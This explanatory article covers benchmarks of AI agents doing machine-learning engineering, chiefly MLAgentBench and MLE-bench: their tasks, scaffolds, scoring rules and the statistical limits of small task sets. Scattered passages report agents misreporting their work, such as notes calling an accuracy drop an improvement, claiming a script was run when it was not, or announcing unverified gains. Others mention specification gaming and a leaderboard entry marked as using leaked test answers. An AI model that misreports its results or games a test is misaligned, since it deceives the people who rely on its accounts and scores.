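# Benchmarks of AI agents that do machine-learning engineering: what they test and what a small number of tasks can show

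## What is a machine-learning engineering agent benchmark?

A machine-learning engineering agent benchmark tests how well an AI system can build machine-learning models. The system gets a dataset, written instructions, a computer and a time limit. It works without human help, writing code, running it and looking at the results, until it submits a trained model or a file of predictions. A program then gives the submission a numerical score. *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024), an early example, contains 13 such tasks, and *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), built at OpenAI, contains 75.

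### Training a model and measuring it

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training means running the model on examples with known answers and changing those numbers, a little at a time, so that its outputs move closer to the answers. One pass through all the examples is an epoch. This process is mechanical, and the engineer's work is to decide how to clean the data, what kind of model to use and how large to make it, how big each adjustment should be (the learning rate), and when to stop.

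A metric expresses the quality of the finished model as one number. For a model that sorts photographs into categories, the metric is usually accuracy, the share of photographs it labels correctly. For a model that predicts a quantity, such as a house price, it is usually a kind of average error, and lower is better. An agent needs to know whether a higher or lower score is better. *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the MLAgentBench paper, describes an agent that moved an error measure from 61.40 to 76.16 and recorded this as progress, because the instructions did not specify that lower was better.

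A model can memorise its training examples, so its accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. Engineers therefore divide their data into three parts. They train the model on the training set, use the validation set to compare versions of the model and choose one, and use the held-out test set only at the end, to measure the final score. They need a separate test set because someone who tries fifty versions and keeps the one with the best validation score has selected partly for luck, so that score will tend to be too high. In a benchmark, the agent never sees the answers for the held-out test set, but it often receives the inputs because it has to submit predictions for them.

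### One run from start to finish

Huang and colleagues printed the complete log of an agent based on Claude 1, a language model that Anthropic released in 2023. The task used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories such as frogs, ships and trucks. The agent received a working but weak training script and instructions to improve the script's performance by more than 10%, train for at most ten epochs, and save predictions for the test photographs in a file.

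The agent listed the files in its folder and read the script, which trains a small neural network for five epochs. It ran the script unchanged and got an accuracy of 52.53%. It then tripled the learning rate and trained again, and accuracy fell to 9.99%, about what random guessing achieves with ten categories. It went back to the original script and tried dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorisation, and got 49.34%. Next it widened two of the network's layers, from 6 and 16 image filters to 32 and 64, and accuracy rose to 64.31%. The agent judged that it had met the goal and submitted.

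The dropout experiment did not test dropout, because the agent's edit created the dropout layers but never connected them to the rest of the network. The edited script therefore trained the same network as the original. The fall from 52.53% to 49.34% was chance, since training starts from random numbers and goes through the examples in random order. The agent wrongly took the difference as an effect of dropout, and its notes describe the fall as an improvement. The notes also record that the agent ran a final script to save the predictions, which it never did (the script for the wider network had already saved a file). Such errors are a good reason to score the files an agent leaves behind and ignore its account of them.

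The set-up also had a weakness. The script printed accuracy on the test photographs after every epoch, so the agent chose between its versions using data that should have stayed hidden. This makes little difference with four versions and a twelve-point gain, but it could make a large difference with hundreds of small variations. Chan and colleagues avoided this problem in MLE-bench by withholding the test answers. Their agents can check whether a submission has the right format, but the checker returns no score. To estimate its performance, an agent must set aside some of its training data as a validation set.

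With that correction, the log shows the experiment loop that nearly all these benchmarks share. The agent reads the instructions and runs any starting solution. It changes the code, trains, checks the result on validation data, and repeats this until it runs out of time or has nothing more to try. Then it submits, and the benchmark scores the submission on the held-out test set.

CIFAR-10 is still used as a test problem in 2026, but the task is much harder. The research group Fulcrum (2026), in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, gave three models the fastest known program for training a network to 94% accuracy on a single graphics processor and told them to make it faster. Claude Fable 5 cut the time from 1.98 seconds to 1.828, counting only changes that passed a human audit. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not beat the record.

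### Agent, scaffold, task and run

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model combined with software, called a scaffold, that lets it act over many steps by reading files, writing and running code, and seeing the results. The scaffold prompts the model, gives it tools and organises its search for a better solution. A task is one problem in a benchmark, with its data, instructions, limits and scoring rule. A run is an agent's complete attempt at one task. Runs of the same agent on the same task can end very differently, so careful evaluators repeat them. Papers often call the repeats seeds, after the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls them trials.

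Many tasks come from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. An organiser posts a dataset and a metric, often with prize money, and participants compete to build the model with the best score. In 2019, researchers from four British universities offered $30,000 in prizes for predicting the magnetic interaction between pairs of atoms in a molecule. Participants can often submit several times a day and see their scores on a public leaderboard, while a private leaderboard, based on other data, decides the final ranking. The public leaderboard works roughly like a validation set and the private one like a held-out test set. Chan and colleagues found that some competitors had fitted their models too closely to the public leaderboard. The top finishers receive bronze, silver and gold medals. A finished competition gives benchmark builders a nearly ready-made task, along with the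 scores of the people who took part.

The scaffold can matter as much as the model. Chan and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4o in three scaffolds and counted how often its submission would have won a medal. It would have won one in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, which was designed for Kaggle competitions, compared with 4.4% and 0.8% with the general-purpose scaffolds OpenHands and MLAB. Part of the reason is that the model tended to stop early in OpenHands and MLAB, sometimes within minutes, although it was instructed to use the full 24 hours. AIDE kept prompting it for a better solution.

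Scores still depend on the scaffold with newer models. *MLExpert* (2026) reports medal rates on MLE-bench Lite, a subset of 22 tasks, for the same models in different scaffolds. MiniMax M3 had a medal rate of 68.2% in the scaffold built for that study and 54.5% in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold. GLM-5.3 did better in Anthropic's Claude Code, with 77.3%, than in the study's scaffold, with 72.7%. A score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, and a table that lists only model names omits half of what was tested. The scale is also coarse, since MiniMax M3's gap of almost 14 points amounts to three of the 22 tasks.

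### How these tests differ from other AI tests

In a question-answering test, each of the model's answers is marked right or wrong. Such a test can contain thousands of questions because each costs very little. Bug-fixing tests are closer to machine-learning engineering, since the agent works on real code over many steps, but each solution still either passes or fails. In SWE-bench Verified, a well-known example, the agent receives a bug report for a Python project. According to Anthropic, a solution passes only if it makes the failing software tests pass without breaking the ones that already passed.

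The result of a machine-learning engineering task is usually a number, such as a model's accuracy, rather than a right or wrong answer. An accuracy of 64.31% is better than 52.53%, but the agent could always have kept trying to improve it. Someone has to decide what result is good enough, or how to combine accuracies, errors and running times from different tasks into one score.

Feedback is also slow. A programmer can often check a bug fix in seconds, while a machine-learning engineer has to retrain the model, which can take minutes or hours. *MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of agents for AI research, names this delay as one of two features that set such work apart from ordinary software engineering. The other is that it is hard to tell which change made the results better or worse, as in the dropout episode.

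A run in MLE-bench can last a full day, so the benchmark also tests how well an agent manages time and hardware. The agents that Chan and colleagues tested in 2024 managed both badly. They ended their own runs by launching commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk, and they rarely considered how long their code would take.

### Why people measure this skill

One reason is practical, since businesses, hospitals and laboratories employ people to build predictive models. The competitions in MLE-bench include detecting breast cancer and predicting how quickly mRNA vaccines degrade. An agent that did this work reliably would be useful, whatever it implied about AI in general.

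The other reason is that AI researchers also spend much of their time training models, comparing variants and trying to improve the result. If agents could take over enough of this work, AI systems would be helping to build their own successors, and progress might accelerate. Chan and colleagues warn that agents able to improve their own training code could advance the strongest models much faster than human researchers do, perhaps too fast for anyone to understand the consequences. They suggest MLE-bench as a measure for the safety policies that set out how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind will track such abilities.

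A direct test would be to give a large team of agents an AI company's computers and data and see what they build. Fulcrum dismisses that experiment as far too expensive, so it uses the small, well-defined task of speeding up CIFAR-10 training as a stand-in. It acknowledges that this task is a long way from training a new frontier model.

### From a few tasks to a general ability

Benchmark results usually come as averages, and three statistical terms are enough to read them. The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of scores. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate from a random sample and the true value. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, usually about two standard errors to each side, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 random samples.

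Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen collection of possible questions. The "true value" is the average score over that whole collection, which represents the underlying skill, and the score on the actual test is an estimate of it. More questions make this estimate more precise. In Miller's illustration, which uses invented scores but real test sizes, a mathematics test with 5,000 questions has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, and a programming test with 164 questions has one of about 3 percentage points.

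Machine-learning engineering benchmarks are far smaller. MLRC-Bench has 7 tasks, FML-bench (2025) has 8, MLAgentBench has 13, and even MLE-bench has only 75. Tasks within one benchmark can also differ greatly in difficulty. On MLAgentBench, Huang and colleagues found success rates ranging from 100% on some older, well-known datasets to 0% on some recent competitions. Replacing two tasks that an agent always solves with two that it never solves would lower its average over 13 tasks by about 15 points, even though the agent is the same. Yet people read that average as a measure of how good the agent is at machine-learning engineering in general.

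## What did MLAgentBench test, and what did it find?

Qian Huang, Jian Vora, Percy Liang and Jure Leskovec of Stanford University released MLAgentBench in October 2023 and described it as the first benchmark for AI research agents that make open-ended decisions. They chose machine learning because its experiments are fairly quick, run entirely on a computer and produce a clear numerical result. The agents they tested are too old for their scores to indicate what agents can do in 2026, but later researchers reused the tasks and the scaffold, and the results still illustrate how an average over 13 tasks behaves.

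### The 13 tasks

Huang and colleagues sorted the tasks into five kinds.

| Kind | Task | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known datasets | CIFAR-10 | Improve a classifier of small photographs |
| | IMDb | Write a classifier that tells positive film reviews from negative ones |
| | ogbn-arxiv | Improve a model that sorts papers by subject, using their citations |
| Introductory Kaggle problems | House Prices | Predict sale prices from a table of features |
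| | Spaceship Titanic | Classify the passengers of a fictional spaceship |
| Recent Kaggle competitions | Parkinson's | Predict the progression of the disease |
| | FathomNet | Recognise sea animals in images |
| | Feedback | Grade essays by learners of English |
| | Identify Contrails | Mark aircraft condensation trails in images |
| Research problems | CLRS | Train a model to carry out classic algorithms on graphs and lists |
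| | BabyLM | Train a language model on about 10 million words |
| Code speed | llama-inference | Make the language model Llama 7B generate text faster |
| | vectorization | Speed up an image network written with nested loops |

The recent Kaggle competitions had opened between two and ten months earlier. The tasks were chosen to vary in difficulty and age, partly to test whether an agent could handle data that its language model had not seen in training.

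### What the agent receives and can do

The agent starts each run with a folder containing the task description, the data, an explanation of the metric and some starter code. The scoring script is in a separate folder that the agent cannot see. The description may limit the size of the model or the number of training epochs, and occasionally suggests a method. For IMDb, the instruction is to adapt BERT, an existing language model, to the reviews.

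The starter code for most tasks is a working but weak model. For IMDb, House Prices, Spaceship Titanic and FathomNet, it does not run as given, so the agent has to write most of the solution. For these four, the benchmark compares the result with a trivial guess, which scores 50% accuracy on IMDb.

The agent chooses from a fixed set of actions. The simple ones are listing, reading, writing, copying and editing files, undoing an edit, running a Python script, and declaring a final answer. A few larger actions make another call to a language model. "Understand File" summarises a long file in light of a particular question, "Edit Script" rewrites a file according to a short instruction, and "Reflection" reviews the notes so far. The environment saves a copy of the folder after every action, so researchers can reconstruct how a run succeeded or failed.

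Huang and colleagues allowed 50 actions per run for agents based on Claude 1 and 30 for agents based on GPT-4, because GPT-4 was expensive. The environment can also enforce a time limit, but the limits they give for the 2023 experiments are in actions. MLE-bench instead limits each run to 24 hours. Under an action limit, an agent can use up its run fixing indentation errors, however fast its code trains.

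Huang and colleagues built their own agent on ReAct, a 2022 method in which a language model writes out its reasoning, takes one action, reads the result and reasons again. They added a template that requires the model, before each action, to reflect on the last result, update a research plan, and state which of its claims an experiment has confirmed and which are guesses. One variant also keeps a research log, a file of summaries from which it retrieves old findings, because the whole history would not fit into the model's input. A second variant has no log and sees only its most recent steps. Later papers call this scaffold MLAB. Chan and colleagues tried it on MLE-bench, and *MLRC-Bench* used it too.

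### Two scores

The main score is the success rate. Huang and colleagues count a run as a success if its final result is more than 10% better than the average result of the starting solution. They score only the final state of the folder, so an agent that finds a good model and then breaks it fails.

How hard it is to improve a score by 10% depends on where the agent starts. If the 10% is relative to the starting score, which is the natural reading, an agent that starts at 50% accuracy has to pass 55%, which means removing a tenth of the errors. An agent that starts at 90% has to pass 99%, which means removing nine tenths of them, and one that starts at 91% cannot succeed because it would need more than 100%. The difficulty also depends on the metric. If the task scored error rate instead of accuracy, an agent that starts at 90% accuracy would only have to cut its error rate from 10% to just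 under 9%, which is an accuracy of a little over 91%. MLAgentBench uses both kinds of metric (the Parkinson's task uses an error measure), so a 10% improvement does not mean the same amount of progress from one task to the next.

The other score is the average improvement over the starting solution, counting only runs that end with a valid submission. On ogbn-arxiv, the GPT-4 agent improved on the starting model by 48% on average. This score avoids the sharp threshold but doesn't reflect how often runs fail, so the two scores have to be read together. An agent that crashes in 24 runs out of 25 and gains 60% in the other one would score higher than an agent that gains 20% every time, although most people would rather use the second agent.

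### What the 2023 agents achieved

Huang and colleagues ran the GPT-4 agents eight times on each task and the Claude 1 agents 25 times. *BudgetMLAgent* (Gandhi, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2024) reprinted the success rates for 11 of the 13 tasks. It left out FathomNet and Identify Contrails because the datasets were too large for the team's computers.

| Task | GPT-4, with log (8 runs) | GPT-4, no log (8 runs) | Claude 1, with log (25 runs) | Claude 1, no log (25 runs) |
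|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25% | 50% | 8% | 48% |
| IMDb | 12.5% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 50% | 87.5% | 40% | 32% |
| House Prices | 25% | 12.5% | 64% | 76% |
| Spaceship Titanic | 25% | 12.5% | 4% | 16% |
| Parkinson's | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Feedback | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| CLRS | 12.5% | 50% | 52% | 40% |
| BabyLM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| llama-inference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
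| vectorization | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the 11 | 18.2% | 22.7% | 15.3% | 19.3% |

(Gandhi and colleagues print 20% as the last average, but their figures for the single tasks come to 19.3%.)

GPT-4 had the higher average in these experiments, but Claude 1 was far ahead on House Prices and slightly ahead on CLRS. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* therefore overstates the result when it says GPT-4 "consistently delivered the best results". Without the log, the two models' averages are less than four points apart, and a single task, ogbn-arxiv, contributes five points in GPT-4's favour. The comparison was also uneven, since Claude 1 had 50 actions and GPT-4 had 30.

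On CIFAR-10, Claude 1 succeeded in 12 of 25 runs without the research log but only 2 of 25 with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that a long history distracts agents on easy tasks, and that agents with a log attempted bigger changes and then got stuck debugging them. They also say that the log generally seemed to help on harder tasks, but the evidence for this is much weaker. With the log, GPT-4's successes out of eight runs rose from one to three on Feedback and from zero to one on Parkinson's, but fell from four to one on CLRS.

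MLAgentBench also tested two existing agents, AutoGPT and one from the LangChain toolkit, with Claude 1 as the model. The paper's own agent did much better on five tasks, including CIFAR-10 and House Prices. On the other tasks, every Claude 1 agent scored close to zero, so those results don't show which agent is better.

### How runs failed, and what they cost

To explain why runs failed, MLAgentBench sorts most of its CIFAR-10 runs into categories, based on a reading of the run records by hand because a language model proved too unreliable for the job. In about 40% of the Claude 1 runs, the agent planned too complicated an edit and got stuck debugging, unable to make the code run again. In another 20%, the agent hallucinated, asserting things that were untrue. Some agents announced an improvement without having run the changed script. One reported that an accuracy of 26.35% was a gain of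 10% over the baseline, although the baseline's 51.80% was printed just above.

GPT-4 mostly avoided both problems but failed because of bad plans, such as throwing away part of the data before checking whether it was useful. The agents made most of their bad plans in the first few steps and rarely recovered from them. Some other runs ended because the prompt exceeded the model's input limit. These findings come from one easy task, so they cannot explain why no agent succeeded on BabyLM or on the code-speed tasks.

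Huang and colleagues put the cost of a run at a few dollars, and added that it rises quickly when divided by the success rate. Gandhi and colleagues later estimated an average of $0.93 per run for GPT-4 without the log and $0.09 for Claude 1. These estimates are rough, because they are based on the amount of text that other models processed on the same tasks, and the one for Claude 1 uses the price of a related model. Dividing by the success rates gives about $4.10 per success for GPT-4 and $0.48 for Claude 1, so GPT-4, which had the higher average success rate, cost more than eight times as much per success. Neither figure includes the cost of the hardware on which the agents trained their models.

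### What changed in the 2024 version

The 2023 version, also presented at a workshop, had 15 tasks. The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 had 13. The two dropped tasks asked the agent to write research tools, one for reviewing literature and one for turning a rough sketch into a formatted list of references. They had no numerical score, and no run completed either of them, though a few came close. The 2023 charts had already left them out, so dropping them did not inflate the 2024 results compared with the earlier ones. But the choice of tasks does affect the average. If the two tasks had stayed in and counted as zero, the best score of 2024 would have been 32.5% instead of 37.5%.

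That best score belonged to an agent based on Claude 3 Opus. In 2024 Huang and colleagues compared seven models: Claude 1, Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Mixtral. GPT-4 had lost first place within a year. Success rates also varied more between tasks. In 2023 they ranged from almost 90% on older datasets down to 10% on recent Kaggle competitions and 0% on BabyLM. In 2024 they ranged from 0% to 100%.

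The 2024 version of the paper still names long-term planning and hallucination as the chief difficulties, but it describes the benchmark more modestly. Its title refers to "Machine Learning Experimentation" instead of the "AI Research Agents" of the 2023 title. The newer wording fits the tasks better, because most of them require a better score on a given dataset, which an agent can get by applying known methods well.

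### What one task is worth

The 13 tasks have equal weight, so each contributes up to 7.7 percentage points to the average. Claude 3 Opus's 37.5% is slightly less than an agent would score by solving five tasks every time and never solving the rest. Reliably solving one more task would raise the score to about 45%. The margin of error around a score like this is wide.

*BudgetMLAgent* shows how a few tasks can move such an average. Gandhi and colleagues built a system in which a cheap model, Gemini Pro, did most of the work and could call on GPT-4 up to five times per run. Without the log, it averaged 33.0% over their 11 tasks, against 22.7% for the original GPT-4 agent. Three tasks added about 20 points to the average: Spaceship Titanic rose from 12.5% to 100%, vectorization from 0% to 75%, and House Prices from 12.5% to 75%. Five other tasks got worse and took away about 10 points, nearly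 half of them through CLRS, which fell from 50% to 0%. If the benchmark had contained two more tasks like CLRS in place of vectorization and Spaceship Titanic, the GPT-4 agent would have averaged about 14 points higher than the new system.

Chance in single runs adds to this. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) trained small open models on records of stronger agents at work and tested them on five of the MLAgentBench tasks, scoring them by normalised performance rather than success rate. Their 14-billion-parameter model averaged 0.21, 0.47 and 0.58 in three repetitions of the same test. Much of this variation comes from runs that fail completely. On IMDb the model's mean was 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.53, which is what two runs at about 0.92 and one at zero would produce. With only five tasks, one such failure lowers a repetition's average by 0.18.

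### Unfamiliar tasks or hard tasks?

Huang and colleagues connect the low scores on recent Kaggle competitions with the models not having seen those competitions in training. In the 2023 abstract they wrote that the competitions were unavailable at that time, but in 2024 they softened this to "potentially" created after the model's training. If familiarity explains the scores, the high scores on older datasets overstate how well an agent would do on a new problem, which is what people usually care about.

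A simpler explanation is that the recent competitions are harder. House Prices is a beginners' exercise that uses a small table of data. Identify Contrails requires a model that marks thin streaks in a very large collection of images. An agent with no prior knowledge of either competition would still do better on House Prices.

The results by task fit difficulty better than familiarity. IMDb dates from 2011 and is one of the best-known datasets in the field, yet Claude 1 failed on it in all 50 runs. Success required just over 55% accuracy, so the agent evidently never produced a working model. On IMDb, unlike CIFAR-10 and ogbn-arxiv, the agent has to write the model itself. The vectorization task involves no new dataset, and replacing loops with faster array operations is a textbook technique, but all four agents scored zero. CLRS came out in 2022 and MLAgentBench classes it as current research,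 yet the agents succeeded in 12.5% to 52% of runs. With the log, GPT-4 succeeded in three of eight runs on Feedback, a recent competition, and two of eight on CIFAR-10, which is no real difference.

Familiarity may still have helped. Many people have published solutions to CIFAR-10 and House Prices, and a model that remembers a good one needs fewer experiments. Later successes do not settle the question. The 14-billion-parameter model trained by Cai and colleagues solved a corrected version of BabyLM in two of three runs, but by 2026 BabyLM was an old dataset and methods for training agents had also improved.

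Separating the two explanations would require pairs of tasks that differ only in age. CIFAR-10, for example, could be paired with an equally large set of new photographs, taken after the model's training ended, with the same number of categories and the same starting script. An agent that did equally well on both would be relying little on its memory of CIFAR-10. MLAgentBench has no such pairs, and it has only four recent competitions, all of which are also difficult, so its results cannot show how much of the gap is due to age.

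## How does MLE-bench turn Kaggle competitions into a test?

MLE-bench is nearly six times the size of MLAgentBench, and it replaces the 10% rule with a comparison against people. Chan and colleagues kept a copy of each Kaggle competition's final ranking, and an agent succeeds at a task if its score would have won a medal. Success therefore depends on how many people entered, how good they were and what tools they had at the time, and no longer on how weak a starting script is.

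### Choosing the competitions

Chan and colleagues started with 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions. They dropped those organised by Kaggle's users, which Kaggle vets less strictly, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. A competition qualified only if winning a medal took skills that machine-learning engineers use today, the description contained everything needed to solve it, and a program could grade the answers offline. The dataset also could not be widely used outside Kaggle, to reduce the chance that models had already seen it. At least two engineers checked each of the 75 competitions selected. Seven more form a separate development set for tuning agents.

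The 75 competitions cover 15 kinds of problem and originally offered almost $2 million in prizes. In one, the agent has to find traces of ink in scans of ancient scrolls. In another, it has to predict which online requests for a free pizza succeeded. The agent must train a model to make the predictions rather than fill in answers from its own knowledge, and it may not look up published solutions.

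Chan and colleagues also estimated how long an experienced engineer would need today to produce a sensible solution, excluding the time spent training models. They put 22 competitions in the low-complexity group (under two hours), 38 in the medium group (two to ten hours) and 15 in the high group (more than ten hours). A sensible solution usually falls well short of a medal, so the groups are only a rough guide to how hard a medal is to win. The best agent of 2024 won a medal in 34.3% of its attempts at low-complexity tasks, but it did about as well on high-complexity tasks (10.0%) as on medium ones (8.8%).

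### Building new test sets

Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a competition ends, so Chan and colleagues usually had to build a new test set. They took 10% of the public training data, hid its answers and left the rest for the agent to train on. Some datasets needed a different split. The taxi-fare competition had 55 million training examples and 9,914 test examples, so the new test set also has 9,914. The scroll competition had three labelled samples, and one of them became the test set. For a few competitions, such as one on detecting insults in online comments, the organisers had released the answers, so MLE-bench uses the original test set.

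A new test set could be easier or harder than the one Kaggle competitors faced. Chan and colleagues therefore checked that the example submission supplied with each competition scores similarly on both sets. Example submissions usually contain placeholder answers, so this is a weak check. The researchers also confirmed that gold-medal submissions get results consistent with the human leaderboard, which is stronger evidence.

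### From a score to a medal

After a run, a program uses the competition's metric to score the agent's submission against the hidden answers, then finds where that score would have ranked on the private leaderboard. MLE-bench then applies Kaggle's medal cut-offs, which depend on how many teams took part.

| Teams in the competition | Places that earn at least bronze | At least silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
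| Under 100 | Best 40% | Best 20% | Best 10% |
| 100–249 | Best 40% | Best 20% | First 10 places |
| 250–999 | First 100 places | First 50 places | First 10 places, plus 0.2% of the number of teams |
| 1,000 or more | Best 10% | Best 5% | First 10 places, plus 0.2% of the number of teams |

These rules are meant to make a medal represent a similar achievement in competitions of any size, but they do so only roughly. A bronze medal requires finishing in the top 40% when 249 teams compete, but in the top 10% when 999 do.

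In the Statoil competition, for example, participants had to tell icebergs from ships in satellite radar images. Chan and colleagues set aside 20% of the competition's 1,604 labelled images, about 321, as the new test set. For each of these, the agent submits a probability that the image shows an iceberg. The metric is log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the correct answer, averaged over all images. Perfect predictions score 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.693.

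According to *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), 3,330 teams took part and the gold threshold is a log loss of 0.11374. Gold goes to the top 10 teams plus 0.2% of the field, which rounds down to 6 more, so the threshold is the 16th-place score. Silver extends to 166th place and bronze to 333rd. An agent with a log loss of 0.105 would therefore win gold.

Suppose this agent gets one more image badly wrong, giving the correct answer a probability of 1% instead of 90%. The loss on that image rises from about 0.1 to 4.6. Averaged over 321 images, this raises the score by 0.014 to 0.119, and the agent would lose its gold medal. With a test set ten times as large, the same mistake would add only 0.0014, and the agent would keep the medal.

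The headline medal rate is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. In a competition where 333rd place is the last to earn a medal, 1st and 333rd place count the same, while 334th place counts as a failure, as does an attempt without a valid submission. Some researchers now prefer the average percentile, which is based on the agent's position on the human leaderboard and has no sharp thresholds. *MLE-World* (2026) found that the two kinds of measure can favor different agents. AIDE won gold in 11.8% of its attempts and a rival search method called Fusion in 5.9%, yet Fusion's average percentile was 10.4 points higher. Fusion produced a valid submission in 96.1% of its attempts, against 78.4% for AIDE. No agent won a medal on nine of the study's tasks, so progress on those tasks could not affect the medal rate.

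### The original experiments

Chan and colleagues gave each agent a machine with 36 virtual processors and one graphics processor. They ran most agents three times on each competition. The exceptions were GPT-4o, which they ran 36 times, and o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, which they ran 16 times.

MLE-bench compares three scaffolds, each running GPT-4o. AIDE, which won the most medals, searches through a tree of programs. The model writes a complete solution, and each later step repairs a broken program or improves a working one. OpenHands and MLAB let the model choose freely among tools, which also gives it more ways to fail. MLAB, for example, often opened files thousands of lines long, which filled the model's context window.

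Chan and colleagues then kept AIDE and changed the model.

| Model in AIDE | Valid submission | Better than the median team | Gold medal | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 82.8% | 29.4% | 9.4% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 54.9% | 14.4% | 5.0% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.1% | 12.9% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 27.3% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 3.0% |

Much of o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o came from submitting valid files more often. About 20% of its valid submissions won a medal, compared with about 16% of GPT-4o's, a much smaller gap than the one between their medal rates across all attempts. The agents did not always use the format checker, although their prompts encouraged it.

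All four models won more gold medals than silver and bronze combined, even though gold is the hardest to win. This may be because standard modern methods beat nearly all the original entrants in some older competitions, so an agent that gets such a method to work there wins gold.

Repeated attempts raised the scores a lot. Chan and colleagues measured this with pass@k, the share of competitions in which at least one of k attempts wins a medal. Suppose an agent has attempted a competition n times and won a medal c times. If someone picks k of those n attempts at random, the chance that they include at least one medal is

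1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The average of this over all competitions is pass@k. An agent that wins a medal in 2 of 16 runs has a 12.5% chance with one attempt, but 1 − 3,003/12,870, or about 77%, with eight. For o1-preview, the medal rate rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o needed six attempts to match o1-preview's single one.

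In their conference slides, Chan and colleagues justify pass@k by noting that, in practice, people can run many attempts and pick the best. But pass@k relies on the hidden test answers to identify the best attempt. An engineer without those answers would have to choose by validation score and would sometimes choose wrongly, so pass@k is an upper limit on what this strategy can achieve.

Extra time helped less, raising GPT-4o's medal rate from 8.7% with 24 hours to 11.8% with 100. It won many of its medals in the first couple of hours, and it sometimes lost one later because AIDE's method of choosing its best solution is imperfect. GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of attempts without a graphics processor, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, differences small enough to be chance. In the logs that Chan and colleagues read, the agent never tried to use the second graphics processor. The experiment therefore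 shows that this agent could not exploit better hardware, but it gives little evidence of how much hardware would help a more capable one.

### From 17% to 78%

OpenAI keeps a public leaderboard where other developers submit results. The best score was 17.1% in October 2024, for o1-preview with AIDE. It reached 31.6% in May 2025, 43.6% in October, 59.6% in December and 77.8% in February 2026. Each entry has a ± figure, which describes only the variation between repeated runs on the same 75 tasks. Most new entries changed both the model and the scaffold, but a few pairs of entries differ mainly in one of the two.

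| What changed | Kept the same | Earlier or weaker entry | Later or stronger entry | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | o1-preview, 24 hours | AIDE, 17.1% | R&D-Agent, 22.4% | 5.3 |
| Scaffold | DeepSeek-R1, 12 hours | ML-Master, 29.3% | InternAgent, 36.4% | 7.1 |
| Scaffold | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 24 hours | Famou-Agent, 43.6% | Famou-Agent 2.0, 59.6% | 16.0 |
| Scaffold | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro, 24 hours | Leeroo, 50.7% | PiEvolve, 61.3% | 10.7 |
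| Model | AIDE, 24 hours | GPT-4o, 8.6% | o1-preview, 17.1% | 8.5 |
| Model | R&D-Agent, 24 hours | o1-preview, 22.4% | o3 with GPT-4.1, 30.2% | 7.8 |
| Model | R&D-Agent | o3 with GPT-4.1, 24 hours, 30.2% | GPT-5, 12 hours, 35.1% | 4.9 |
| Time | PiEvolve, mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 12 hours, 52.0% | 24 hours, 61.3% | 9.3 |

Better scaffolds contributed at least as much as better models in these pairs. The largest gain, 16 points, came within three months and without a change of model. The split is rough because R&D-Agent probably improved between its entries, so some of the gain in the model rows probably came from the scaffold. The GPT-5 entry also had half as much time as the one before it, so the table may understate what GPT-5 added.

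Other studies confirm that scaffolds matter this much. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo (2025) raised the medal rate on the 22 low-complexity tasks from 39.6% to 47.7% with a better combination of search strategy and ways of modifying a solution. The agent in *MLEvolve* (2026) reached 61.3% on the leaderboard in 12 hours, while PiEvolve took 24 hours to reach the same score. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) concludes from similar differences that scaffolding alone does not produce robust skill that carries over to other settings, and proposes training the model itself on such tasks.

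The jump from 61.3% to 77.8% is harder to explain. The top entry, Disarray, combines four models from three companies in a scaffold whose code is not public, so outsiders can't tell how much each part contributed. The leaderboard also marks it as an agent that uses leaked test answers, and the best score among entries without that mark is 61.3%. OpenAI has identified four competitions whose files reveal the answers. Even if Disarray won all four only because of the leaks, and its competitors won none of them, this would account for 5.3 of the 16.5 points. The rest could be real progress or could include gains from leaks that OpenAI has not listed.

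Between o1-preview's entry and Disarray's, the medal rate rose in all three complexity groups, from 35.9% to 90.9% in the low group, from 8.5% to 72.8% in the medium group and from 11.7% to 71.1% in the high group.

Research groups have continued to use all 75 competitions since then. *Praxist* (2026) tested an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro on all of them. *ScienceFlow* (2026) ran its agent three times per competition, and the agent won at least one medal in 54 of the 75, or 72%. It had a medal-winning result within four hours in 35 competitions. The 72% counts the best of three runs, so it is not comparable with Disarray's 77.8%, which is an average over single runs.

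### The Lite version and other subsets

OpenAI recommends MLE-bench Lite, made up of the 22 low-complexity competitions, for those who find the full benchmark too expensive. Their datasets take up 158 gigabytes, compared with 3.3 terabytes for all 75. Eight of the 22 are image-classification tasks.

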